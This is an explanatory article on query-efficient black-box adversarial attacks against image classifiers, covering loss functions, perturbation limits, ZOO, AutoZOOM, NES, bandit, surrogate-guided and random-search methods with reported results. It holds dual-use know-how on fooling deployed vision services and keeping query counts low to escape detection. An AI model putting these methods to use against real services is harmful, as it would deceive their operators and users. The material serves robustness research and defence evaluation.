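# Query-efficient black-box attacks on image classifiers, and the use of perceptual similarity constraints

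## How a black-box attack works and what it is allowed to do

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes an image and returns a score for each class it has learned, such as "tabby cat" or "school bus". Its prediction is the class with the highest score. An adversarial example is an image altered slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong but a person would still name it correctly. Researchers have known since about 2013 that such images can fool neural networks.

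Most early attacks assumed full access to the network, known as the white-box setting. An attacker who has the network's parameters can compute a gradient, which shows for every pixel value at once whether raising or lowering it would reduce the score of the correct class. A black-box attacker has no access to the parameters or the gradient, and can only submit images to the classifier under attack, called the target classifier, and read its answers. Submitting one image and receiving one answer counts as a query, and a good query-based attack finds an adversarial example with few queries.

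### The attack as a search problem

A digital photograph is a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, the list has 150,528 entries. The values run from 0 to 255, and researchers often divide them by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1. Write x for the original image, y for its correct class and f_k(x) for the score of class k. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, state the attacker's task as a constrained optimisation:

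minimise L(f(x′), y) over images x′ with all values in [0, 1], subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

L is a loss, a single number that falls as the classifier comes closer to a mistake. The difference x′ − x is the perturbation, and ε (epsilon) is the perturbation limit, the largest size allowed under some stated measure. Keeping the values between 0 and 1 ensures that x′ is still an image.

A white-box attacker can follow the gradient of L downhill, but a black-box attacker knows L only at the images it has already queried. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) describes the standard attack as a loop. Starting from the original image, the attacker repeatedly generates a candidate inside the limit, submits it, and keeps it only if the loss has gone down, until the classifier makes a mistake or the queries run out. Much of the difference between attacks is in how they generate the candidate, a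 step that can itself take several queries.

### Margin loss, cross-entropy and the attacker's goal

The usual choice for L is the margin loss, the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class:

L = f_y(x′) − max over k ≠ y of f_k(x′)

While it is positive, the classifier is still right. Below zero, some other class has overtaken the correct one and the attack has succeeded. Suppose a classifier knows three classes, and the photograph shows a cat:

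| Image | Cat | Dog | Fox | Margin loss | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 3.0 − 2.0 = 1.0 | cat |
| First trial change | 2.8 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 2.8 − 2.2 = 0.6 | cat |
| Later trial change | 2.4 | 2.6 | 0.7 | 2.4 − 2.6 = −0.2 | dog |

The first trial change does not fool the classifier, but it lowers the loss from 1.0 to 0.6, so the attacker keeps it and builds on it. Some papers compute the margin from probabilities instead of raw scores. Converting scores to probabilities preserves the order of the classes, so the loss keeps its sign but changes in size (here 1.0 becomes 0.44 and −0.2 becomes −0.09).

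The attack in this example is untargeted, meaning that any wrong answer counts as success. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a class t and succeeds only if the classifier predicts t, which is much harder when there are many classes. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested both kinds of attack on Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Under the same perturbation limit, a successful attack took 197 queries on average if it was untargeted and 4,584 if it was targeted.

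One can adapt the margin loss to the targeted case by subtracting the score of t from the best score among the rest. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that this wasted queries. They suspect that the strongest rival keeps changing from one step to the next, so that successive changes to the image partly cancel. They used the cross-entropy loss instead, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to a class. In terms of raw scores:

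L = −f_t(x′) + log(sum over all k of exp f_k(x′))

The sum includes every class, so lowering this loss raises the probability of t relative to all the other classes combined. If the attacker in the example had targeted "dog" from the start, the cross-entropy would have fallen from 1.37 to 1.11 and then to 0.68, as the probability of "dog" rose from 25% to 33% and then to 51%. An untargeted attacker can also use cross-entropy, by increasing it for the correct class.

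### How large a change the attacker may make

Nearly all of this literature measures the perturbation with either the l-infinity norm or the l2 norm. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value in the image. The l2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is ordinary straight-line distance. On ImageNet, with values scaled from 0 to 1, the usual limits are 0.05 for l-infinity and 5 for l2. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) still uses both. A stricter l-infinity limit of 8/255, about 0.031, is also common.

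On the 0-to-255 scale, 0.05 is 12.75 levels. A mid-grey value of 128 may therefore range from 116 to 140, and the attacker may change every value in the image independently. Under 8/255, the same value may range from 120 to 136. Attackers tend to use the whole allowance, so in successful l-infinity attacks most values change by exactly plus or minus ε.

An l2 limit restricts the combined size of the changes to all the values in an image, so the attacker can choose how to distribute them. Spreading an l2 length of 5 evenly over 150,528 values changes each one by only 3.3 levels out of 255. The attacker could instead use nearly all of it to turn eight black pixels white and leave the rest of the picture alone. Changing every value by the full 0.05 would give an l2 length of about 19, so the l2 limit is tighter overall but allows much larger changes at any one spot. Some code works on the 0-to-255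 scale throughout, where an l2 limit of 5 becomes 1,275, and both figures appear in the same papers.

These limits do not guarantee that a person would miss the change, because a norm only roughly measures what people notice. Andriushchenko and colleagues say that all the attacks they compared at 0.05 leave visible marks, and that they kept that limit because the earlier papers had used it. They describe the perturbations at 4/255 as imperceptible. At that limit, their attack still failed on only 0.3% of images against ResNet-50, another standard ImageNet network, but the average number of queries rose from 73 to 652. A query count is therefore hard to interpret without the limit.

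### What the attacker gets to see

The loop above assumes that each answer contains the score of every class, but deployed services often return less. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks, sorts the possible answers into three kinds: scores for all classes, scores for the top few, and the predicted label alone. Attacks that use scores are called score-based, and those that use only the label are called label-only or, in many papers, "decision-based" or "hard-label".

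In the cat example, an attacker who sees scores learns from the first trial change that the margin has shrunk. If the classifier returns only labels, the answer is "cat" both before and after the change, so the query seems to reveal nothing. The label stays constant over large regions of image space and changes only at the boundary between two classes, so an attacker who starts at the original photograph cannot tell which small changes move the image closer to that boundary.

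Label-only attackers therefore usually swap the objective and the constraint. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) formulates the problem as minimising the distance between x′ and x, on condition that the classifier gets x′ wrong. The attacker starts with an image that the classifier already gets wrong, however different it looks, and works back towards the original.

Seeing only the top few scores is a smaller handicap for an untargeted attacker, since the correct class and its nearest rival are normally both on the list. For a targeted attacker it hurts, because the chosen class may not appear at all. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, dealt with this by starting from a picture of the chosen class and blending in the original step by step, keeping the chosen class on the list throughout. They measured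 what each kind of access cost in targeted attacks on Inception v3, with an l-infinity limit of 0.05:

| What each answer contains | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top class and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top label alone | 90% | 2.7 million |

The absolute numbers are out of date, as attacks of every kind now need far fewer queries. Label-only attacks still need many more than score-based ones. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) reports dozens of queries for the strongest score-based attacks and thousands for label-only attacks. The middle row, where the attacker sees the top score, is less settled. When Suya and colleagues ran targeted attacks with this access, a label-only attack that ignored the score mostly outperformed those that used it. More information should not make an attacker worse off, so the likely explanation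 is that researchers have neglected this setting. The survey found only one earlier attack designed for it, even though real services commonly offer this kind of access.

### Attacks that never query

A transfer attack is another way to attack a classifier without access to its parameters. The attacker uses white-box methods to compute an adversarial example on a surrogate model, a network the attacker owns that does a similar job. The same image often fools the target classifier too. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) defines the pure form of this attack as one in which the attacker sends no queries to the target while preparing the image.

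Transfer attacks are less reliable than query-based attacks, especially when they are targeted. Ilyas and colleagues cite an earlier transfer attack on the commercial service Clarifai in which only 18% of the targeted examples transferred. They compare this with 94% to 99% for their own query-based attacks, although on a different classifier. Transfer attackers lack the feedback that lets a query-based attacker adjust the image after every answer. Hybrid attacks combine the two methods, for instance by using the surrogate model to find a starting point and then refining it with queries. They assume more than a pure query-based attack does, because they need a surrogate that resembles the target.

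### Why queries are scarce

Queries cost money. Ilyas and colleagues report that in 2018 Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. At that rate, their median attack with full scores would cost about $28, and their median label-only attack about $6,500. Google Cloud also charges per image for image recognition, with the first 1,000 images each month free.

Queries also take time. Google Cloud's quota allows 1,800 label-detection requests a minute, so 2.7 million queries would take at least 25 hours. They can also reveal the attack, because an attacker submits the same picture again and again with tiny differences, and a service that records recent queries can look for that pattern. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) notes that label-only attacks often need tens of thousands of highly similar queries. Fu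 and colleagues note that detection in effect caps the number of queries, and so pushes attackers to use fewer of them, even if that takes more computing time.

Researchers run the target classifier on their own machines, so these limits don't apply to them. They simulate the limits by setting a query budget, the largest number of queries an attack may make on one image before it counts as failed. Ilyas and colleagues allowed up to a million for their attack with full scores. Andriushchenko and colleagues call 10,000 standard for untargeted attacks. The 2026 defence papers use lower budgets, 2,500 in Fu and colleagues and 1,000 in Javeri and colleagues.

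The success rate is the share of images originally classified correctly that the attacker gets misclassified within the limits on queries and perturbation. Papers usually also report the average or median number of queries, generally over successful attacks only, so comparing these counts between attacks with different success rates can be misleading.

### Why researchers attack classifiers this way

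Some of the interest in black-box attacks comes from security. Ilyas and colleagues made Google's Cloud Vision service label a photograph of skiers as "dog", using a looser l-infinity limit of 0.1. The attack worked even though the service returned a list of varying length with scores that were not probabilities. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) recommends using black-box attacks to evaluate deployed services, whose parameters outside testers cannot get.

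Black-box attacks are more commonly used to test defences, including ones whose parameters are fully available. Many defences that looked strong had only made the gradient useless, for example by flattening it or hiding it in noise. A white-box attack that follows the gradient then fails, even though adversarial examples still lie close to the original image. Researchers call this gradient masking. Andriushchenko and colleagues give an example with a defence that averages the classifier's answers over random points around the image. Under a standard gradient-based attack at 8/255, the defended ImageNet classifier seemed to keep 76.1% accuracy. Their black-box attack, which uses no gradient, reduced it to 0.4%. Black-box attacks that estimate the gradient from queries can still fail for the same reason as white-box ones.

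### The families of attack

- Gradient estimation: the attacker queries points scattered around the current image and combines the answers into an approximate gradient to follow.
- Bandit methods: the attacker also estimates a gradient, but reuses earlier estimates and the similarity of neighbouring pixels, so that each new estimate needs fewer queries.
- Random search: the attacker tries one random change at a time and keeps it only if the loss falls.
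- Evolutionary search: the attacker draws a batch of trial changes from a search distribution, a probability distribution over possible changes, and shifts it towards those that did best.
- Label-only attacks: the attacker starts from a misclassified image and moves towards the original while the label stays wrong.

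## Estimating the gradient from scores, and bandit methods

An attacker who sees the classifier's scores can approximate the gradient by altering the image slightly and measuring how the loss changes. Javeri and colleagues list this as one of the two common score-based approaches, along with random search.

The simplest way to do it is the method of finite differences. Write e_i for a change of 1 in the i-th value of the image and 0 everywhere else, and δ for a small number. The i-th entry of the gradient is then approximately

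(L(x + δe_i) − L(x)) / δ

The attacker needs one query for L(x), which is reused for every entry of the gradient, and one more for each value in the image. Inception v3 takes images of 299 by 299 pixels in three colours, or 268,203 values, so each estimate requires 268,204 queries. That is about 27 times the usual limit of 10,000 queries for the whole attack, and the attacker would need a new estimate at every step.

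An attack can succeed with a poor estimate of the gradient. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) tried a one-step attack that moves every value in the image by 0.05, up or down according to the sign of its entry in the gradient. They used the true sign for a random 20% of the values and a random sign for the rest. About half the random signs were also correct, so about 60% of all the signs were correct, compared with 50% for pure guessing. The classifier still misclassified more than 60% of 1,000 ImageNet images.

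Researchers usually judge an estimate by its cosine similarity to the true gradient, which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The length of the estimate hardly matters, because the attacker chooses the step size separately.

### ZOO and AutoZOOM

*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) made finite differences workable on ImageNet. The name stands for zeroth-order optimisation, which means minimising a function using only its values. ZOO has no fixed perturbation limit and minimises the squared l2 size of the perturbation plus a constant times the margin loss, which cannot fall below zero. It computes the margin from log probabilities because a well-trained classifier often gives nearly all the probability to one class.

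At each step, the attacker picks 128 values at random, estimates the gradient for those alone, and updates them, rather than estimating the whole gradient first. Each estimate uses two queries, one with the value raised by 0.0001 and one with it lowered by 0.0001. This two-sided difference is more accurate than the one-sided formula but takes 256 queries per step (a full two-sided gradient would take 536,406).

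The attacker also searches for a coarse perturbation of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, which has only 3,072 numbers, and enlarges it smoothly to full size before adding it to the image. If this grid is too restrictive, the attacker moves to 64 by 64 and then 128 by 128. On the finer grids, the attacker samples more often from regions where the perturbation is already large, which tend to lie near the main object.

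With the 32-by-32 grid alone, ZOO fooled Inception v3 on 88.9% of 150 images in untargeted attacks. Each attack could take up to 1,500 steps, or 384,000 queries. The average l2 size of the perturbations was 1.2, about three times that of a strong white-box attack. Chen and colleagues also ran a targeted attack on one deliberately hard image, trying to make the classifier label a bagel as a grand piano. This attack moved gradually from a coarse grid to finer ones, and first succeeded at step 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries. Without the gradual move, it had still not succeeded after 20,000 steps, which they attributed to the large number of values to search.

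Tu, Ting and colleagues (2018), in *AutoZOOM*, replaced single values with random directions. The attacker draws a random direction u of length 1 across the whole perturbation and measures the slope of the loss along it:

g = b · (L(x + βu) − L(x)) / β · u

Here β is a small step and b is a scaling factor. Two queries give a very rough estimate for all the values at once, and averaging over more directions improves it. AutoZOOM uses a single direction per step until the classifier first makes the required mistake, and can then average over several to shrink the perturbation.

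AutoZOOM also searches in a compressed space. A decoder turns a short list of numbers into a full-size perturbation. The decoder is either the same smooth enlargement as in ZOO or half of an autoencoder, a network trained to compress images and reconstruct them. The attacker can train the autoencoder in advance on unlabelled images, without querying the target classifier. Tu and colleagues ran targeted attacks on 50 ImageNet images against Inception v3, with all four attacks searching about 3,000 numbers:

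| Attack | Success rate | Average queries to first success |
|---|---|---|
| ZOO, smooth enlargement | 76% | 2,226,405 |
| ZOO, autoencoder | 92% | 1,588,920 |
| AutoZOOM, smooth enlargement | 100% | 14,229 |
| AutoZOOM, autoencoder | 100% | 13,525 |

ZOO's first successes had smaller perturbations, but the gap in queries is about as large when Tu and colleagues count until both attacks reach the same perturbation size. Nearly all of the reduction comes from the random directions, probably in part because AutoZOOM takes a step after every 2 queries and ZOO after every 256. The autoencoder needs only 5% fewer queries than plain enlargement, and Tu and colleagues recommend plain enlargement for testing classifiers because it needs no training. Without any compression, though, AutoZOOM could not complete the ImageNet attacks within 200,000 queries.

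### NES, step by step

The attack with full scores that Ilyas and colleagues ran in 2018 also uses random directions. They took it from natural evolution strategies (NES), a general method for optimising without gradients. The attacker considers a cloud of images scattered around the current one and tries to lower the average loss over the cloud. The cloud is the search distribution, here Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The gradient of the average loss has a convenient form:

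gradient of E[L(x + σu)] = (1/σ) · E[L(x + σu) · u]

E is the average over random u, whose entries are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The right-hand side contains only values of L, which the attacker can query. One step of the attack goes as follows.

1. Draw m random directions u_1, …, u_m, each with one normal random number per image value.
2. For each direction, query the two images x + σu_i and x − σu_i.
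3. Weight each direction by the difference between the two losses, and average:

   g = 1/(2mσ) · Σ [L(x + σu_i) − L(x − σu_i)] · u_i

4. Move every value of the image by a fixed amount η against the sign of its entry in g. Then clip any value that has moved more than ε from the original back to the limit:

   x ← clip(x − η · sign(g))

Ilyas and colleagues set σ to 0.001, η to 0.01 and ε to 0.05, and used 50 queries per estimate, which makes 25 pairs.

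For example, an image might have only two values and a true gradient of (2, −1). If the first direction drawn is (1, 1), the slope along it is 2 − 1 = 1. The paired losses then differ by 2σ · 1 = 0.002, and the direction contributes 1 · (1, 1) = (1, 1), which on its own would push the second value the wrong way. If the second direction is (−0.5, 1.5), the slope is −1 − 1.5 = −2.5, and the contribution is −2.5 · (−0.5, 1.5) = (1.25, −3.75). The two contributions average to (1.125, −1.375). The proportions are well off, but both signs are right, and the step in an l-infinity attack uses only the signs.

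Querying both a direction and its opposite removes a large source of noise. With one query per direction, each direction would be weighted by the loss itself, which might be 2.3 at one point and 2.301 at another, so the useful difference would be tiny compared with the part they share. Subtracting the loss at the opposite point cancels the shared part. Subtracting L(x), as AutoZOOM does, also cancels it, and then each further direction needs one query instead of two.

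The targeted attacks on Inception v3 with full scores took a median of 11,550 queries, and therefore about 231 gradient estimates. Ilyas and colleagues estimate that their attack needs two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than earlier gradient-estimation attacks such as ZOO. They did not compare the two directly, because ZOO minimises the l2 norm and their attack works within an l-infinity limit.

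### How much a query can reveal

Each of those estimates is extremely poor. Cheng, Wu and Zhu (2021), in *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms*, show that an estimate made from slopes along q random directions in d dimensions has, at best, an expected squared cosine of q/d with the true gradient. For 25 directions in 268,203 dimensions, this gives a cosine of about 0.01. A cosine of 0.1 would take about 2,700 directions, and a cosine of 0.5 about 67,000.

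The attack still works because it adds up many such steps. The errors in different estimates are independent and partly cancel, while the small correct component accumulates. If the gradient stayed the same, 200 estimates from 25 directions each would together be as accurate as one estimate from 5,000 directions, which has a cosine of about 0.14 with the true gradient.

Could a cleverer formula get more out of the same queries? Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry answered this by comparing NES with least squares, a standard method for fitting unknowns to measurements. Suppose the attacker has measured the slope of L along k directions. Put the directions in the rows of a matrix A and the slopes in a vector y. The unknown gradient g satisfies Ag = y, which is k equations in d unknowns. Since k is far smaller than d, infinitely many vectors fit, and least squares picks the shortest. Up to scale, the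 two estimates are

least squares: Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹y

NES: Aᵀy

They differ only in the factor (AAᵀ)⁻¹, which corrects for overlap between the directions. In 268,203 dimensions there is hardly any overlap to correct, because two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.002. With suitable scaling, AAᵀ is then close to the identity matrix and the factor makes almost no difference. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry prove that, with probability at least 1 − p, the inner product with the true gradient is larger for least squares than for NES by at most a quantity of order

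√((k/d) · log³(k/p)) · ‖g‖²

This bound shrinks to zero as d grows, but its constants are loose. For 100 queries in 300,000 dimensions, the exact bound is 5/4 · ‖g‖², although the inner product for least squares can never exceed ‖g‖². Standard estimates for random matrices give stronger evidence that the two methods do nearly the same thing, since they put all the eigenvalues of AAᵀ within about 4% of 1 in this case.

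Least squares is the best an attacker can do without prior knowledge. The measured slopes determine the part of the gradient that lies in the space spanned by the queried directions. They contain no information about the part perpendicular to that space, and if every gradient is equally plausible, the best guess for that part is zero. This gives the projection of the gradient onto the space of queried directions, which Cheng, Wu and Zhu prove has the highest cosine. They also find that, for smooth convex functions, the guaranteed total number of queries grows in proportion to d and does not depend on how many directions the attacker uses per step. A classifier's loss is not convex, so this result is only a guide, but it suggests that changing the number of directions per step can't remove the dependence on d.

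### What the attacker knows in advance

An attacker can estimate a classifier's gradient with fewer queries because the gradient has some predictable structure. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry call the attacker's advance knowledge of this structure a prior, and they use two.

The time prior is the assumption that the gradient changes slowly along the path of the attack. In NES attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, the true gradients at successive steps had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, and some correlation remained at much larger step sizes. NES estimates each gradient from scratch, although the previous estimate is still nearly valid.

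The data prior is that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients, just as they tend to have similar colours. The attacker can therefore use tiling, which applies the same change to every pixel in a square tile. To test the prior, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry replaced the true gradient in each tile with its average over the tile, separately for each colour channel. On 5,000 images, the averaged gradient kept a relatively high cosine similarity to the true gradient, even for large tiles.

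A tile k pixels wide covers k² pixels, so tiling divides the number of unknowns by k². For Inception v3, rounding up to whole tiles:

| Tile width in pixels | Grid | Numbers to search | Queries for one full estimate | Cosine at which tiling breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no tiling) | 299 × 299 | 268,203 | 268,204 | – |
| 2 | 150 × 150 | 67,500 | 67,501 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 50 × 50 | 7,500 | 7,501 | 0.17 |
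| 10 | 30 × 30 | 2,700 | 2,701 | 0.10 |

The last column accounts for the accuracy lost by tiling. Let A be the cosine between the true gradient and its blocky version. An estimate made of tiles can't have a cosine above A with the true gradient, however many queries the attacker uses. For small numbers of queries, tiling multiplies the cosine by about k · A, which has the same effect as using k² · A² times as many queries. If tiles of width 6 kept a cosine of 0.5, the smaller search would cut the number of queries by a factor of 36 and the blockiness would raise it by a factor of 4, so the attacker would need a ninth as many. If A is below 1/k, tiling makes the estimate worse.

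ZOO and AutoZOOM exploit the same similarity between neighbours by using coarse grids. Cheng, Wu and Zhu point out that under any such restriction, the best perturbation may lie outside the space the attacker searches. The bagel image was such a case, since ZOO could not find even an untargeted attack on the 32-by-32 grid.

Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry examined the gradients of 5,000 images and did not find that a few large entries dominated them, either pixel by pixel or after re-expressing the gradients in two other standard ways. That pattern would have been a useful prior, because an attacker could then have estimated the gradient with compressed sensing, a set of techniques for recovering such signals from few measurements.

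### The bandit algorithm

To use both priors, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry turned to bandit optimisation, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). In each round, a player chooses an action and learns only that action's reward, and the rewards may change between rounds. Here the action is a guess at the direction of the gradient, and the reward is how well the guess lines up with the true gradient. The attacker can measure this with finite differences, by moving the image slightly in the guessed direction and seeing how much the loss changes.

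The attacker keeps a latent vector v, the current guess, from round to round and never resets it during an attack. It starts at zero and has one entry for each tile and colour, or 7,500 entries with tiles of width 6. Each round goes as follows, where L is a loss that the attacker wants to lower.

1. Draw a random direction u of the same size as v, with normal entries scaled so that its length is about 1.
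2. Form two variants of the guess, v + δu and v − δu. Enlarge both to the size of the image by copying each entry across its tile.
3. Query the image moved a distance ζ along each variant, and compute

   Δ = [L(x + ζ(v + δu)) − L(x + ζ(v − δu))] / (δζ) · u

4. Update v with Δ, by one of the rules below.
5. Move the image against the guess and clip it to the limit. In the l-infinity case, this is x ← clip(x − h · sign(v)), with v enlarged as before.

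If L rises more along v + δu than along v − δu, then v should contain more of u, and Δ points along u. Otherwise it points the opposite way. (The printed pseudocode computes Δ from the negated loss and then adds it to v, so anyone implementing the method from the paper has to flip one sign.)

For l2 attacks the update is simply v ← v + ηΔ, where η is a learning rate, and the image moves along v scaled to unit length. For l-infinity attacks only the sign of each entry matters in the end, so v stays between −1 and 1 and the attacker uses a rule called exponentiated gradients. It converts each entry of v to a number p between 0 and 1, updates that, and converts it back:

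p = (v + 1)/2

p ← p · exp(ηΔ) / [p · exp(ηΔ) + (1 − p) · exp(−ηΔ)]

v = 2p − 1

One can read p as the attacker's confidence that this entry of the gradient is positive. The value v equals the hyperbolic tangent of the sum of all the values of ηΔ so far. If an entry starts at 0 and receives ηΔ = 0.5 twice, it rises to 0.46 and then to 0.76. If the next round gives −0.5, it falls back to 0.46. The attacker therefore adds up the evidence from every round, but each entry stays between −1 and 1.

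When L is nearly linear over the distance the queries cover, v cancels out of the difference in step 3, leaving the equivalent of one pair of NES queries. The method is then close to NES with a single pair of queries per step, tiles, and a memory that lasts the whole attack. A budget of 10,000 queries allows 5,000 of these steps, but only 100 steps of NES at 100 queries per step, the setting Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry found best for NES in l-infinity attacks.

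### How much the priors save

Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry ran untargeted l-infinity attacks on Inception v3 with 10,000 images and up to 10,000 queries per image. For the bandit attacks, they set h to 0.01, η to 100, δ to 1 and ζ to 0.1, and used tiles of width 6. They do not give the perturbation limit in their results table, though they used 0.05 in their one-step experiment.

| Attack | Images on which it fails | Average queries, successes only | Average queries on images where NES succeeds |
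|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 1,735 |
| Bandits, time prior | 11.6% | 1,781 | 1,214 |
| Bandits, both priors | 4.6% | 1,117 | 703 |

On the images that NES could solve, the time prior needs 30% fewer queries. It slightly raises the average in the middle column only because the attack now also succeeds on harder images, which take more queries. If every failure is counted as 10,000 queries, the averages become about 3,570 for NES, 2,730 with the time prior and 1,530 with both priors.

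With the same settings, bandits with both priors also beat NES in l-infinity attacks on ResNet-50 (3.4% failures against 10.4%) and on VGG-16, an older network (8.4% against 10.5%). In l2 attacks, they failed less often than NES on Inception v3 (15.5% against 34.4%) but more often on VGG-16 (17.2% against 11.6%). The settings came from a search on Inception v3 alone, which may explain the difference between the two networks.

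NES and Bandits are still used as baselines. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) builds on six score-based attacks, including these two. Square Attack, which does not estimate a gradient, needs far fewer queries than either.

### Gradients borrowed from a surrogate model

The gradient of a surrogate model is another prior, which the attacker can compute exactly without querying the target classifier. If the two networks have learned similar things, their gradients will point in partly similar directions.

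Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, combined this with queries in a method called P-RGF. It starts from RGF (random gradient-free estimation), which averages one-sided differences over q random directions as AutoZOOM does. P-RGF tilts the directions towards the surrogate's gradient. Let s be that gradient scaled to length 1, and r_i a random unit direction perpendicular to it. The attacker queries along

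u_i = √λ · s + √(1 − λ) · r_i

With λ = 0 the attacker ignores the surrogate's direction, and with λ = 1 the estimate is simply the surrogate's gradient. The best value depends on α, the cosine between the surrogate's gradient and the true one. With D as the number of values in the image, Cheng, Dong and colleagues derive

λ = (1 − α²)(α²(D + 2q − 2) − 1) / (2α²Dq − α⁴D(D + 2q − 2) − 1)

This holds when α² lies between 1/(D + 2q − 2) and (2q − 1)/(D + 2q − 2). Below that range λ is 0, and above it λ is 1.

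For Inception v3 and their setting of 50 directions, the upper threshold is a cosine of 0.019. If the surrogate's gradient has a higher cosine than that, the attacker should use it directly, without querying any random directions. By comparison, 50 random directions yield a cosine of just 0.014. Matching a surrogate with a cosine of 0.1 would take about 2,700 random directions.

The attacker has to estimate α. One query gives the slope of the target's loss along s. Dividing that slope by the length of the true gradient gives α, and the attacker can estimate the length from the slopes along a few random directions. Cheng, Dong and colleagues use 10 directions and re-estimate the length every 10 steps, so estimating α takes about two queries per step. They found that the surrogate's gradient was most useful at the start of an attack and became less useful as the image moved away from the original.

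They ran untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, with an l-infinity limit of 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries. The surrogate was ResNet-152. Each cell gives the success rate and the average number of queries over successful attacks:

| Attack | Inception v3 | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 87.5%, 1,850 | 95.6%, 1,477 | 94.5%, 1,405 |
| Bandits, both priors | 94.7%, 1,099 | 95.1%, 288 | 96.5%, 651 |
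| RGF | 94.4%, 1,565 | 98.8%, 1,064 | 99.4%, 990 |
| RGF with tiles | 97.2%, 1,034 | 100%, 502 | 99.7%, 595 |
| P-RGF | 93.8%, 979 | 98.5%, 635 | 99.0%, 507 |
| P-RGF with tiles | 97.3%, 812 | 99.7%, 370 | 99.6%, 388 |

Plain RGF does better than NES on all three networks, although both use random directions and no prior. One likely reason is that RGF's one-sided differences measure almost twice as many directions with the same number of queries. RGF with tiles, which keeps no memory between steps, also has a higher success rate than the bandit method on all three networks. On VGG-16, RGF with tiles succeeded on every image, with an average of 502 queries. The bandit attack averaged 288 queries when it succeeded but failed on 4.9% of the images, and counting each failure as 10,000 queries raises its average to about 760. Tiling therefore seems to account for much of the bandit method's gain,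 and a simpler estimator can use it too.

The surrogate cuts the average number of queries by 37% on Inception v3, 40% on VGG-16 and 49% on ResNet-50, which belongs to the same family as the surrogate. When the attack already uses tiles, adding the surrogate cuts queries by between 21% and 35%. It does not raise the success rate. The attacker also has to weight the surrogate's gradient correctly. With λ fixed at 0.5, P-RGF succeeded on only 85.4% of images on Inception v3, worse than RGF without a surrogate.

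Cheng, Wu and Zhu later analysed a safer way to combine the two, which is to query along s itself as well as along the random directions and project the gradient onto all of them. The expected squared cosine is then

α² + (1 − α²) · q/(D − 1)

This is never lower than the q/D of random directions alone, so a bad surrogate only adds one query per step. The same formula applies if s is the previous gradient estimate, which gives another way to use the time prior.

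*Efficient Black-box Adversarial Attacks via Bayesian Optimization Guided by a Function Prior* (2024) reports newer l-infinity results on ImageNet for RGF and P-RGF without tiles. Using the surrogate raised the success rate from 54.5% to 72.9% on Inception v3, but only from 44.2% to 52.7% on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. The paper's own attack did better than P-RGF by using the surrogate's whole loss function as a first guess at the target's, instead of using only the surrogate's gradient.

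All these savings depend on a suitable surrogate. ResNet-152 was trained on the same 1,000 ImageNet classes as the networks under attack, but someone attacking a commercial service may have no such model. Google's Cloud Vision service, for example, did not publish a full list of its labels when Ilyas and colleagues attacked it, so an attacker could not simply train a network on the same classes. Because P-RGF needs a surrogate, its query counts are not directly comparable with those of NES or Bandits, which need only the target classifier's outputs.

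## Random search, sign search and Square Attack

An attacker who estimates gradients uses most of the queries on the estimates. NES, for example, needs 50 queries to choose a direction before moving the image. Random search does not estimate gradients. The attacker draws a random change from the search distribution, submits the changed image, and keeps the change only if the loss falls.

Rastrigin introduced random search in 1963. Every query tests an image that could itself be the adversarial example, the loss never rises, and there is no learning rate to tune. However, a rejected proposal gives the attacker very little information. The number of queries therefore depends on how often a proposal lowers the loss and by how much, so most of the effort in designing such an attack goes into the search distribution.

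### SimBA

*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) introduced SimBA, which takes fewer than 20 lines of code. The attacker chooses a step size α and an orthonormal set of directions, meaning that each has length 1 and is perpendicular to all the others. The loss is the probability of the correct class.

1. Pick a random direction q that the attack has not used yet.
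2. Query x′ + αq. If the probability of the correct class falls, keep the change and go on to the next direction.
3. Otherwise query x′ − αq, and keep that change if the probability falls. If neither works, leave the image as it was.

If the loss rises along q, it usually falls along −q. The first query succeeds about half the time, so an update takes an average of 1.4 to 1.5 queries.

Guo and colleagues tried two sets of directions. In the pixel version, each direction changes one colour value of one pixel. In the cosine version, SimBA-DCT, each direction is a wave pattern across the whole image, taken from the discrete cosine transform. The attacker starts with the lowest eighth of the frequencies, which are the broadest waves, and adds another 1/32 after trying all the available directions. In a test on ResNet-50, at least one of the two signs lowered the probability for 98% of the low-frequency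 directions, but for only 73% of the single-pixel ones.

Because the directions are perpendicular, Pythagoras' theorem gives the length of the perturbation. Each accepted step adds α² to the squared length and each failed step adds nothing, so after T steps the perturbation δ_T satisfies

‖δ_T‖₂ ≤ α√T

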